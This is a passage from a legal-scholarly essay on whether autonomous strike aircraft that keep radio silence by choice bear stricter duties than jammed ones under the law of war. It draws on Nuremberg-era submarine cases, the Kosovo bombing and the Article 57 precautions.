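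Military need affects how the rules apply. Under proportionality, destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city counts for much more than destroying one in storage. This advantage is the same whether the attacking jet is jammed or silent. A silent force might add that its jet will survive to fly other missions, but that advantage comes from staying silent and is harder to count as a result of destroying the launcher. The rule on precautions depends heavily on the word "feasible", whose meaning is harder to settle when the force has planned its silence.

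Under the principle applied to Rendulic, attackers are judged on the information available to them at the time. Defense Department officials repeated this when the department updated the Manual in July 2023, describing decisions based on good-faith assessments of that information. Planners who saw an empty farmyard at 14:00 would not have broken the law simply because a bus came later. But they also knew how old the picture would be when the jet arrived. In the fully silent version, they knew that nothing they learned after 14:00 could reach the jet, because they had arranged it that way. A good-faith assessment has to include that knowledge. Planners who expect jamming know only that later orders may not get through.

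### Needing a weapon and pleading necessity

Arguments about autonomous weapons often shift between the legal principle of military necessity and predictions about what armed forces will want. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), then both teaching at the US Naval War College, keep the two separate in *Out of the Loop*. They predicted that "operational realities" would probably lead the United States to stop requiring a person in lethal targeting decisions. They wrote that operating a single Predator drone could take at least 55 people, that an uncrewed aircraft tied to an operator stops working once an enemy cuts the link, and that future combat might be too fast for people to follow.

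They treat the legal question separately, asking whether a weapon complies with the rules states have made to balance military necessity against humanity. They oppose a ban, but they think existing law would already prohibit some conceivable designs, however useful. When they wrote, no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. Russia's V2U drone has since made the practical side of their prediction look sound, but it has no bearing on the legal side.

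Geoffrey Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, starts from a different need, every commander's wish to achieve results with less risk to friendly troops. His test is how confident a force can be that the weapon will comply with the law, and he does not treat the commander's wish as a legal justification. He compares the anti-personnel landmine with the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship. Neither can judge whether its target is lawful. Many states have banned the mine because civilians walk where armies lay it, while the Phalanx causes little controversy because almost nothing except an attacking missile approaches a warship that low and fast.

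Corn's test suggests that a radio-silent aircraft searching an empty stretch of ocean for warships may raise few legal problems, while the same aircraft searching farmland for launchers may raise serious ones, even if the force's need for silence is equally great in both places.

Corn also describes the human soldier as a kind of autonomous weapon system, because soldiers make their own judgements in combat. An infantry patrol may lawfully fight while out of radio contact, so by extension an aircraft's lack of contact doesn't in itself make its attack unlawful. The attack's legality depends on whether the aircraft can reliably follow the rules where it is operating, and pleading necessity doesn't change that for either a jammed force or a silent one.

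Forces also cite lost contact as a reason to accept less human supervision than they would otherwise keep. That reason looks weaker if the force cut the contact itself, and several areas of law similarly limit a party's reliance on a need it created.

### States that caused their own difficulty

The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, set out circumstances that can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation. Article 23 covers *force majeure*, where an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. A typical example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into another country's airspace. Extra difficulty or expense is not enough.

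A state cannot use this plea if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. An arbitral tribunal rejected Burundi's plea of impossibility against a Libyan investment company because the supposed impossibility resulted from Burundi's own decision. A negligent state cannot use the plea either. After German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds by mistake in 1915, Germany attributed the bombing to the airmen's negligence, undertook to punish them and made reparation.

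An order to stay silent could not count as *force majeure*, since the force itself gave the order. Jamming comes closer, because the enemy may defeat every countermeasure. But *force majeure* requires that the obligation itself be impossible to meet, and jamming does not make it impossible to spare civilians, because a force can program an aircraft to turn back when it loses contact. The force would have a better case if the enemy also took away the aircraft's ability to turn back, for instance by corrupting its navigation.

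Necessity under Article 25 is a different plea from military necessity. It excuses a state for breaching an obligation when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of others. The state has to use any other lawful means first, even if they are more costly or less convenient. The plea also fails if the state contributed substantially to the situation. The drafters made this bar stricter than the one in Article 23. That bar applies only if the situation is actually due to the state, so a small or unwitting contribution does not defeat a plea under Article 23.

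The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 amid public opposition, and later argued that ecological necessity justified this. The Court accepted that a state may sometimes plead necessity, but said the state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. It was not convinced that abandoning the works was Hungary's only option. It also found that Hungary could not have relied on the plea anyway, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation.

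A force that goes silent and then says that nobody could approve the attack would have similar trouble. It had other means, such as sending one still picture, and it created the silence. It could answer that the peril was the launcher aimed at a city, which it did nothing to create, and that silence was only part of how it dealt with that peril. This answer has some merit. The Court asked who had helped to bring about the necessity, and a silent air force has brought about only the lack of a human decision. But its claim that it had no other way to deal with the peril depends on that lack.

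All of this is an analogy, because the Articles excuse states for breaches, and a silent force will normally deny that it has committed one. The Articles also leave military necessity to the law of war. Under humanitarian treaties, a state can plead necessity only where the rules themselves provide for it. A state acting in self-defence must also obey those rules, even if it has been invaded.

The law of war does not seem to have a general rule against pleading a need that a force created itself. German troops were in Norway only because Germany had invaded it, yet the tribunal did not hold this against Rendulic when it considered his fear of a Soviet attack. This fits the principle that the rules of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. If courts traced every difficulty back to the decision that caused it, an invading army could never rely on military necessity, even where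 the rules provide for it.

The same tribunal was much less forgiving of ignorance that a commander had brought on himself. It held that a general in charge of occupied territory who receives inadequate reports has to ask for better ones. If he doesn't, he cannot "plead his own dereliction as a defence", as the United Nations War Crimes Commission records the ruling. The judges found it hard to believe that a senior commander would let himself lose touch with what was happening in his area during a war, although they allowed that unexpected events might occasionally cause this. They also held commanders responsible for what happened in their absence as a result of their own orders or policies.

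The contrast between Rendulic and List fits jamming and silence better than the Articles do. The Arctic winter kept Rendulic from seeing the enemy, while List failed to act on reports that reached his headquarters. Jamming is closer to Rendulic's case. Chosen silence falls between the two, because the force decides not to receive information but may have a sound military reason. The tribunal was condemning neglect, and a commander who orders silence after weighing what he will no longer learn has not been neglectful, though he would still answer for what his order led to.

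### The criminal-law comparison

Criminal law offers a more graduated approach. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, contains a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater evil. Subsection 2 of that defence (section 3.02, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Justification*) covers people who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, which explains Hawaii's version of the section, they lose the defence only for offences where recklessness or negligence is enough for guilt.

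Suppose a hiker recklessly ignores a storm warning and has to break into a cabin to survive. If recklessness is enough for the offence of damaging property, the hiker cannot plead necessity against that charge. The hiker can still plead necessity against a charge that requires intent.

Even in the United States, this rule has limited authority. Michael Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence. The states that have one restrict it heavily, and Hoffheimer calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". The rule is useful here as a way of thinking about blame, but no court would apply it to an air campaign.

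The American legal scholar Paul Robinson developed the idea further in a 1985 article on causing the conditions of one's own defence. He proposed judging the act separately from the earlier conduct that made it necessary. If someone starts a fire and then has to burn a neighbour's field to stop it spreading to a village, they should burn the field, and the law should treat that act as justified. The law can still hold them liable for starting the fire, according to what they intended or foresaw at the time.

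Robinson's approach fits autonomous weapons well, although he was not writing about them. At 14:30 nobody decides whether to fire at the launcher beside the bus. The last human decisions came earlier, when the planners chose the target, wrote the instructions and ordered the silence. Blame must therefore depend on what they knew then and what they did about it. Their silence looks reckless if they knew that refugees were using the road and left out a listening window that would not have hindered the mission, but not if they chose a remote area and programmed the jet to turn back on detecting other vehicles. The same questions apply to planners who send a jet into heavy jamming.

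### Unwilling or unable

The argument for treating silence more strictly than jamming is that a silent force has chosen not to communicate, whereas a jammed force cannot. A silent jet's radio still works, so it could contact a human when it detects something unexpected. If an order to stop transmitting counted as an inability to communicate, any commander could remove the need for human approval by ordering silence. The force would then be the only judge of its own necessity, which was Root's objection to *Kriegsraison*.

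Defenders of silence can reply that the enemy's sensors compel it. If sending a picture would almost certainly get the aircraft shot down, the force has no real choice. Submarine commanders made a similar plea after the Second World War. Article 24 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers such cases under the heading of distress. It lets a state excuse an official's breach of an obligation if he had no other reasonable way to save lives in his care. He acts voluntarily, but the danger leaves him no real choice.

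Distress covers only human lives, however, and nobody is aboard an uncrewed jet. The crew of a ground station could make a better case, since their own transmissions may draw artillery fire. That danger would justify keeping the station silent or moving it, but it would not explain why the jet cannot send a picture by another route, such as a satellite. A force that stays silent only to save the jet is protecting equipment and future missions. These have military value, but the force is still choosing to stay silent.

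A jammed force could often restore contact, but most remedies for jamming put people or equipment at risk, and the force may reasonably decide against them. It then resembles the silent force, which could also restore contact by accepting a risk. A jammed force is strictly unable to restore contact only if it has tried every remedy or has no time to try any. The two conditions still differ, because the silent force can usually restore contact faster and more surely. In the listen-only version of the example, it can do so with one short order.

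The other main reply is that jamming is foreseeable. A Ukrainian unit that attacks a Russian command bunker expects to meet jammers, and Schmitt and Thurnher warned of the problem in 2013. A force that buys an autonomous weapon because it expects jamming can't later call the jamming unforeseen. It chose to send the aircraft where it expected jamming, just as a silent force chose to switch off its transmitter.

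This reply defeats the view that jamming is pure misfortune, but it supports silence less than it appears to. It shows that both forces must answer for their planning, which weakens jamming as an excuse but does not strengthen silence. Foreseeing an enemy's action also differs from taking the action oneself. A general who attacks a defended town foresees that the defenders will shoot, but he does not cause their fire, and the law of war does not require him to call off the attack for that reason.

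Planners who expect jamming may reasonably hope that the link will hold long enough for a person to approve the attack. Planners who launch a fully silent mission with no scheduled break in the silence have accepted before take-off that no person will look at the target again.

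## How were submarines and high-flying bombers judged when they put survival first?

An aircraft keeps radio silence, much as a submarine stays submerged, so that the enemy cannot find and attack it. Submarines lost that protection whenever they surfaced to look after the crews of ships they meant to sink, and governments and courts had to decide whether the danger excused them from their duty to those crews. A similar dispute arose in 1999 over NATO pilots in Kosovo, who flew above the reach of Yugoslav air defences but could see less of what they bombed. Any lessons for a silent autonomous aircraft are inferences, because none of these cases involved an autonomous weapon and all of them involved crews who could die, which an uncrewed aircraft does not have.

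### A rule that submarines could hardly keep

By long custom, a warship that captured a merchant ship could sink it only after bringing the people on board to safety. A large surface ship had room for them, but a submarine did not, and it had too few men to sail a captured ship into port. The custom broke down in the First World War, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association. Germany followed it at first, then announced in November 1914 that it would sink every enemy merchant ship it met and could not always protect those on board. In May 1915 a U-boat sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 100 Americans. After the outcry, Germany limited its submarine attacks until February 1917. The United States entered the war soon after that.

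Governments then wrote the custom into a treaty. Part IV of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in full in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1935), held submarines to the same rules as surface ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted, no warship could sink it before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea and weather were good enough and either land was close by or another vessel could take people on board.

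In June 1935 Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the Commons that Germany would accept these rules whatever other powers did. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour member, asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep to them if it could win by breaking them. Eyres Monsell replied that this would mean "a policy of despair", since nobody could then make a treaty with anyone. The rest of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936. According to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, the submarine rules had no time limit, and a protocol signed that November repeated them word for word so that other states could join.

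The Protocol made no allowance for the submarine's own safety, so a commander who could not get the ship's crew to safety had to leave the ship alone. *Down Went McGinty*, a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article, had already made this argument. A submarine had to approach unseen and then had only a few minutes to order the ship to stop. Even if the ship obeyed, there was nowhere safe to put the people on board, so the ship "cannot legally be destroyed". A treaty signed at Washington in 1922, which never took effect, had been more explicit. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, it required a submarine that could not comply with its rules to give up the attack and let the ship go.

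### Dönitz at Nuremberg

At the start of the war, Hitler ordered his navy to obey the Protocol. According to the Naval Submarine League, this meant the U-boats could no longer stay undetected and were much less effective, and Germany lifted the restrictions one after another. Early in 1940 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in Standing Order 154, "Have a care only for your own ship," and told his captains not to pick up survivors, whatever the weather or the distance to land.

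Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, recounts in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* that the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found Dönitz in breach of the Protocol for telling his captains not to rescue the crews of merchant ships. Harbin does not quote the judges about commanders who could not comply. The finding suggests that the judges did not accept danger to the submarine as a general excuse, but it is not conclusive, because the order also applied to captains who could have helped survivors without much risk.

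Dönitz believed that rescuing survivors endangered his submarines. In a transcript held by the Harvard Law School Library (1946), he testified that he had lost boats because their captains stayed to help survivors, but he admitted that he could not prove it, since the boats were gone. An air force would have the same difficulty if a jet broke radio silence to send a picture and then vanished. It might never learn whether the transmission had given the jet away, and it could go on believing for years, without good evidence, that transmitting is fatal.

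Dönitz received ten years in prison, but the tribunal did not base the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. This was partly because of his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, who wanted written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. The American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted on sending the questions. Nimitz replied that US submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if this meant "undue additional hazard" to the submarine or would stop it from continuing its mission.

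Harbin concludes that Nimitz's answers proved the rule impractical and that breaking it became an unpunishable offence. The second point fairly describes what happened to Dönitz, but the tribunal still found that he had broken the law. That both sides acted this way is a good reason not to punish only the losing side, but it does not show that a submarine commander was entitled to sink a ship whose crew he could not protect.

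For silent aircraft, the Protocol is most useful as a model for a new rule. It required submarines to protect the people aboard a merchant ship before sinking it, even though this exposed the submarine, and it accepted that submarines would lose much of their value against merchant ships. A treaty could similarly forbid an aircraft to attack unless a person had approved the target at the time, so silent aircraft would have to break silence or go home. Without such a treaty, a silent force can deny breaking any rule, which Dönitz could not. But states may abandon such a rule in war, as the United States did with the Protocol. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, despite its treaty obligations.

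But U-boats had a stronger reason to stay hidden than uncrewed jets do. A captain who surfaced to pick up survivors risked everyone in his boat, while an uncrewed jet that sends a picture risks only equipment and missions.

### How the exception grew

The US Navy later wrote both of Nimitz's reasons into its rules. Under its handbook for commanders, a submarine must search for survivors after an attack unless doing so would bring undue additional hazard or prevent it from completing its mission. In that case, it must pass on the survivors' location at the first opportunity to a ship, aircraft or shore station that can help. The handbook also lets a submarine attack a merchant ship without first getting the crew to safety if the enemy has made its merchant shipping part of the war effort and, in that encounter, getting the crew to safety first would put the submarine in imminent danger or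 prevent it from completing its mission.

The Naval Submarine League's article on a possible war over Taiwan calls this last allowance "an exception that swallows the rule". It compares the allowance to letting ground troops ignore the law of war whenever obeying it would prevent them from accomplishing their mission. The criticism applies even more strongly to an uncrewed aircraft. It has no crew to protect, so the "danger" half of the exception doesn't apply. That leaves the "mission" half, and a commander can say of almost any silent flight that transmitting would put the mission at risk.

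On 4 March 2026 the submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. AP's *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026) reports at least 87 dead and 32 rescued. The Dena was a warship, so the Protocol did not apply and the submarine could attack without warning. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 still required "all possible measures" to find and collect the shipwrecked after the engagement.

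Nobody expected the submarine to take the Iranian sailors aboard. Rachel VanLandingham, a former US Air Force lawyer, and Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading both regarded the frigate as a lawful target, and a US official said that the United States had given the ship's location to the Sri Lankan authorities. Brian Finucane, a lawyer formerly at the State Department, thought the United States should at least explain what measures had been possible, and Eugene Fidell, a lawyer at Yale, asked whether rescuers were close enough. The frigate also sent its own distress call almost immediately and reportedly sank within two or three minutes, according to Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026).

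This arrangement requires less of a hidden attacker than the Protocol did, but a submarine that cannot surface must still arrange a message. By analogy, a jet that cannot stream video could be required to send a single image or a short report. The analogy is imperfect because a submarine sends its message after the attack and can wait until it has moved away, whereas a request for approval has to go out beforehand, when detection would do the most harm.

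*Naval robots and rescue* (2019), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that states should demand that uncrewed systems meant for war at sea have some capacity to contribute to search and rescue. The captain of a submarine built in 1940 could not change its lack of space for survivors, but designers can decide what a new machine will be able to do. The article does not discuss radio silence. If its argument were applied to a silent aircraft, it would weaken a force's claim that the aircraft could not send a brief, hard-to-detect message when the force had not fitted it with the means to do so.

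### The Peleus and the traces on the water

One U-boat captain went beyond leaving survivors behind and had them killed in order to stay hidden. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports Vol 1* (1947) describes how Heinz Eck's submarine U-852 sank the Peleus, a Greek steamship chartered by the British government, in the middle of the Atlantic on the night of 13 March 1944. Most of the ship's crew of 35 were Greek or British, and most of the crew seem to have reached two rafts or pieces of floating wreckage. The submarine surfaced, and its crew questioned one of the survivors about the ship and its destination. Then, on Eck's orders, they fired machine guns at the rafts and threw hand grenades. The firing went on for about five hours. Three men lived, and a Portuguese steamer picked them up more than 25 days later.

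An air attack later forced U-852 ashore in East Africa. The submarine's log recorded that it had sunk the ship. In October 1945 a British military court in Hamburg, with two Greek naval officers among its members, tried Eck and four of his crew. The prosecution charged them only with killing the survivors, not with sinking the ship.

Eck pleaded operational necessity and did not plead superior orders. He said he had instructions to stay concealed as far as possible, because so many U-boats had been lost in that part of the ocean. Aircraft could spot the wreckage and learn where he had struck, and rafts might carry signalling equipment. He had also heard that aircraft attacked a U-boat even though it had rescued survivors and showed a Red Cross sign, and he took this as proof that the enemy put military reasons first.

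Eck had reason to be afraid. Captain Adalbert Schnee, a U-boat officer who had sunk about 30 ships and had briefed Eck before he sailed, testified that the Germans had lost every boat of this type in the area in the preceding months. These boats were the largest and slowest in the fleet, and Allied aircraft could follow one once they had found it. Traces of a sinking would remain visible for days, and a submarine could cover only about 150 nautical miles in a night, which would make little difference to aircraft searching for it. But when the Judge Advocate, the court's legal adviser, pressed Schnee on whether he would have done what Eck did, he answered, "I would not have done it."

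The Judge Advocate told the court that firing on helpless survivors was a grave breach of the law of nations. He accepted that killing an unarmed person to save one's own life might sometimes be justified. But he said that machine guns were a poor way to sink rafts, and that a patch of oil would have marked the spot anyway. A captain mainly concerned with saving his boat, he said, would have left at top speed, yet Eck had stayed for five hours. The court convicted all five men. Eck, the officer August Hoffmann and the ship's doctor, Walter Weisspfennig, died by firing squad on 30 November 1945. The engineer Hans Lenz, who had objected to the order but later fired a gun himself, received a life sentence, and a junior sailor named Schwender received 15 years.

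According to the commentary in *Law Reports Vol 1*, the Peleus case does not decide whether operational necessity can ever excuse killing the shipwrecked, because Eck could have protected his boat better without doing so. *The Peleus Trial*, a teaching extract from the International Committee of the Red Cross, asks students whether firing on the shipwrecked could be lawful under the 1949 Geneva Conventions if it were the only way to remain undetected. The doctrine of necessity that the judges applied in the Hostages case in 1948 suggests that it could not, since the ban on killing the shipwrecked contains no exception for concealment.

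The Judge Advocate's method in Eck's case can also be applied to radio silence, although the conduct is very different. Eck attacked protected people, the men on the rafts, in order to hide, while a jet keeping radio silence aims at a military target and gives up a chance to notice civilians near it. The Judge Advocate asked whether the accused had behaved like someone who really needed to hide, and whether the harmful measure would have hidden anything.

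An investigator could ask the same about a silent aircraft. If the jet had its radar on during the approach, or the enemy was already tracking it, keeping the video link off would have concealed very little. The explosion will also reveal that an attacker is nearby, as the oil patch would have done, so silence protects the jet less once it has fired. The objection is much weaker before then, because silence may be what lets the jet reach its target. Like Eck, the planners would also have to explain why the jet did not simply leave.

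The Judge Advocate's possible exception was for someone who kills to save his own life. A commander who wants to bring an uncrewed aircraft home could not rely even on that exception, because no crew member's life is at stake.

### Kosovo from 15,000 feet

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 9 June 1999. For part of the campaign its aircraft flew no lower than 15,000 feet, about 4.6 kilometres, to stay out of reach of Yugoslav air defences. Critics accused the alliance of fighting a "zero casualty" war, keeping its pilots safe by flying too high to tell soldiers from civilians. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, appointed a committee to advise whether to open an investigation.

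According to the committee's report, a pilot near Djakovica saw burning villages at about 10:30 on 14 April and, close to the newest fire, three dark green vehicles that looked like troop carriers. An F-16 bombed the leading vehicle at 11:10, and a second F-16 dropped a bomb at 11:48. The crew of a third aircraft identified a large convoy on a main road as Yugoslav army vehicles and attacked it at 12:19. Two Jaguars bombed and missed, and the first F-16 returned to drop three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. At around 12:40 somebody passed on a doubt about the target, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys that large. At about 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target.

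Refugees had been travelling in the convoys, many of them on tractors. The attacks killed 70 to 75 civilians and injured about 100. NATO first denied responsibility and then accepted it. It explained that the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye from that altitude, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. The pilots were therefore relying on their eyesight when the video already on board was better evidence.

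The committee saw nothing unlawful in flying above the enemy's defences, but said commanders still had a duty to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians. It thought modern technology had let NATO do so in the vast majority of cases. NATO released 23,614 munitions and killed about 500 civilians, and the committee did not think these figures indicated a campaign aimed at causing heavy civilian losses. The figures are little help in judging whether the altitude limit caused the deaths at Djakovica.

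On the convoy, the committee found that the aircrews had not attacked civilians deliberately. It accepted that they could have benefited from looking from a lower altitude at an early stage, but found that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to support criminal charges. It also gave weight to the fact that the attack stopped once the crews suspected that civilians were present. That seems generous, because the committee's own timeline puts about 20 minutes between the recorded doubt and the order to stop. The committee recommended no investigation, and Amnesty International (2000) notes that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the advice.

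This decision concerned criminal charges and is weak evidence for any broader conclusion. The committee worked entirely from documents, relied heavily on NATO press statements and did not visit Yugoslavia. CBS News (2000) reported that it also did not interview the people who directed or flew the campaign. Human Rights Watch, which the committee quoted, judged NATO more harshly. General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, later ordered crews not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones, and Human Rights Watch saw this change as an admission that NATO had taken too few precautions.

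In one respect, the committee's reasoning helps a force that keeps radio silence. If a force may lawfully fly where its pilots see less, it may presumably also fly where its operators see nothing for a while, provided it has another way to tell soldiers from civilians. NATO could point to cameras, trained crews and a record of more than 10,000 strike sorties. A force that relies on software to make that distinction would need comparable evidence about the software.

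The committee did not resolve how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger to spare civilians, and lawyers still dispute it. A pilot who dropped to 5,000 feet to look at the tractors might have died, but an uncrewed jet that flies lower or sends a picture puts no pilot at risk. The aircraft still has some value in law, because the committee also cited the view of A.P.V. Rogers, a British general and military lawyer, that a commander choosing weapons may consider stocks and likely future needs. On that view, a scarce jet would count, though for much less than a human life.

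The report raises the same issue about secrecy. On 23 April NATO bombed the state television building in Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning because it would have endangered the pilots. The committee found the evidence contradictory, because foreign journalists seem to have known about the attack in advance, and it did not decide whether the danger to pilots was a good enough reason. With no pilots to protect, a force would have to justify withholding a warning by citing the risk to the aircraft or to the success of the attack.

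Another incident in the report shows that live contact also has limits. On 12 April a crew guiding a bomb by video towards a railway bridge at Grdelica saw a passenger train too late to divert the bomb. NATO said the crew had under a second of warning, and the committee thought they had less than seven or eight seconds even by a critic's estimate. The crew then bombed the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee advised against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew was reckless to drop the second bomb when they knew about the train.

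At Djakovica, contact with other people stopped the attack, though late, after someone questioned the size of the convoy and an order went out to the aircraft. The altitude limit had reduced what the pilots could see, but people who might know better could still reach them. A jet that was listening but not transmitting could also have received that order, whereas one doing neither would have carried on attacking.

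## Which precautions are still feasible when silence is part of the plan?

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that NATO was following a rule in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war, when it paused its attacks at Djakovica to check what was in the convoy. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and choose the target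 that endangers civilians least when several would be equally useful.

The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, argue that Article 57 largely matches customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Article 57 covers air attacks on targets on land, such as the launcher. How it applies to chosen silence must be inferred, because the lawyers who have written about precautions and lost contact had in mind enemy interference or autonomous weapons in general.

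### What states mean by "feasible"

Treaty rules on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) includes among the relevant circumstances the military advantage, the nature of the target, the weapon's technical characteristics, the risk to the attacker's forces and the other means available. An attacker can cite the risk to its forces to defend radio silence, but breaking that silence may be one of the other means available.

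On joining the Protocol, several states declared what commanders can be expected to know. Austria referred to information "actually available" when the commander decides, and the United Kingdom to information "reasonably available". The two phrases may mean the same for a jammed force, which cannot get a picture from its aircraft. They may differ for a silent force, because the jet has a picture that it could send. The force could reply that it decided at 14:00, when there was no such picture. But according to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

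In *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Laurie Blank argues that when an enemy shuts down the satellites, navigation signals and data links that advanced forces rely on, the duties stay the same but the ways of carrying them out change. A commander who normally verifies targets by drone must still verify them by whatever other means are available when no drone can fly. She worries that officers will come to treat proportionality as a rule for wars with good surveillance, or will apply it only cursorily. She also raises the case of an autonomous weapon that loses its connection after launch, but leaves it as an open question.

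Blank's reasoning helps a jammed force more than a silent one. She accepts that a force can do less when it has fewer tools, but a silent force still has its tools and would have to argue that using them is too dangerous. Her practical advice, however, suits silence well. She wants planners to study beforehand where civilians live and how they move, and a force that schedules its own silence knows when it will need that knowledge.

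A force may still be barred from attacking after it has taken every feasible precaution. Quéguiner writes that a commander may attack only if convinced, on all the information available to him, that the target is military, and must seek more information if in doubt. Blank quotes the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein making a similar point about proportionality, that an attack expected to cause excessive harm must not go ahead, whether or not the attacker has precision weapons. If nothing more can be learned about the farmyard, that may be a reason for the jet to return without attacking.

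### Verifying the target and its surroundings

Attackers have to check both the target and its surroundings, and information about the two goes out of date at different speeds. A missile launcher is a military objective by its nature, and it will still be one in half an hour. The ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects of this kind, partly because their status is unlikely to change between a person's decision and the strike. The surroundings, however, can change within minutes. Quéguiner says attackers must check them and must update their information if time has passed since they planned the attack.

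When the enemy jams both ends of the link, or the jet keeps full silence, headquarters can still question scouts or study satellite pictures, but it cannot send the jet what it learns. After the last contact, only the jet's own sensors and software can do any checking. Under listen-only silence, headquarters can use every source except the jet's camera and send the jet a correction. Because headquarters can feasibly keep checking, it ought to arrange for someone to watch the farm rather than rely on a scout who happens to be in position to see it.

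In the example, the operators told the jet to strike any launcher it finds, so it also has to tell launchers from other vehicles. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to hit utility trucks used by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. An enemy may also put out decoys, as Yugoslavia did in 1999. Hitting a decoy wastes a bomb, but mistaking an ordinary lorry for a launcher may kill its driver.

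The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and her colleagues quote, states that when an attacker has no direct view of the target, "even greater caution is required." It was referring to long distances and darkness, but operators who cannot see through their aircraft's camera are in much the same position. Bruun and her colleagues also report that experts at a 2022 workshop in Stockholm listed what the user of an autonomous weapon should know, including how and when the user can interact with it. A silent force can know this better than a jammed one, because it sets the times for contact itself.

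Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a person to perform it, and that software may one day do it as well as people or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon by hand. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that technical safeguards do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If Jensen is right, losing contact matters only to the extent that the software does worse than a person with a live picture, and that gap is the same under jamming and chosen silence. Under the ICRC's view, planners must be able to judge before launch whether every strike the jet might carry out would be lawful.

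### Silence as a choice of method

Attackers must take precautions in choosing their "means and methods", a phrase Quéguiner reads broadly. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at times when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to fly along the length of bridges in towns when attacking them, so that bombs dropped too early or too late would fall in the river instead of on houses. If the timing and direction of an attack are matters of method, the decision about when an aircraft may transmit surely is too, because it determines what the attackers can see and whether they can stop the attack.

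The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, including movements before combat, so it would apply even if emissions control were a general security measure and not part of any attack.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a force from precautions that would have been feasible with another means or method. Its examples are weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene and weapons that make a warning impossible. If a different weapon would allow a person to step in before the strike, the attacker may have to use it. The same reasoning should apply to radio silence. A force that has ordered its jet not to transmit has to show why a method that included a picture was not practicable, not just that no picture was available.

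Planners facing jamming must compare weapons, routes and times of attack, but they have to accept the jamming unless they can destroy or avoid the jammer. Planners who intend to use silence must make the same comparisons and also compare full silence with less drastic forms. Full silence is the hardest to defend, because the jet could usually keep listening at little risk. The ICRC says that attackers may in some circumstances have to prefer an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention to one that does not. Listen-only silence, or at least a listening window, would often meet that requirement without exposing the jet.

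The main objection is that the law does not oblige forces to use their best equipment. Blank cites American, Canadian, Australian and German military manuals that reject any general duty to use precision weapons. The American manual lets a commander hold such weapons back for other engagements. Quéguiner argues more strictly that no state has to buy precision weapons, but a state that owns them must use them when practically possible. The two sides may be fairly close in practice, since both make the duty depend on feasibility.

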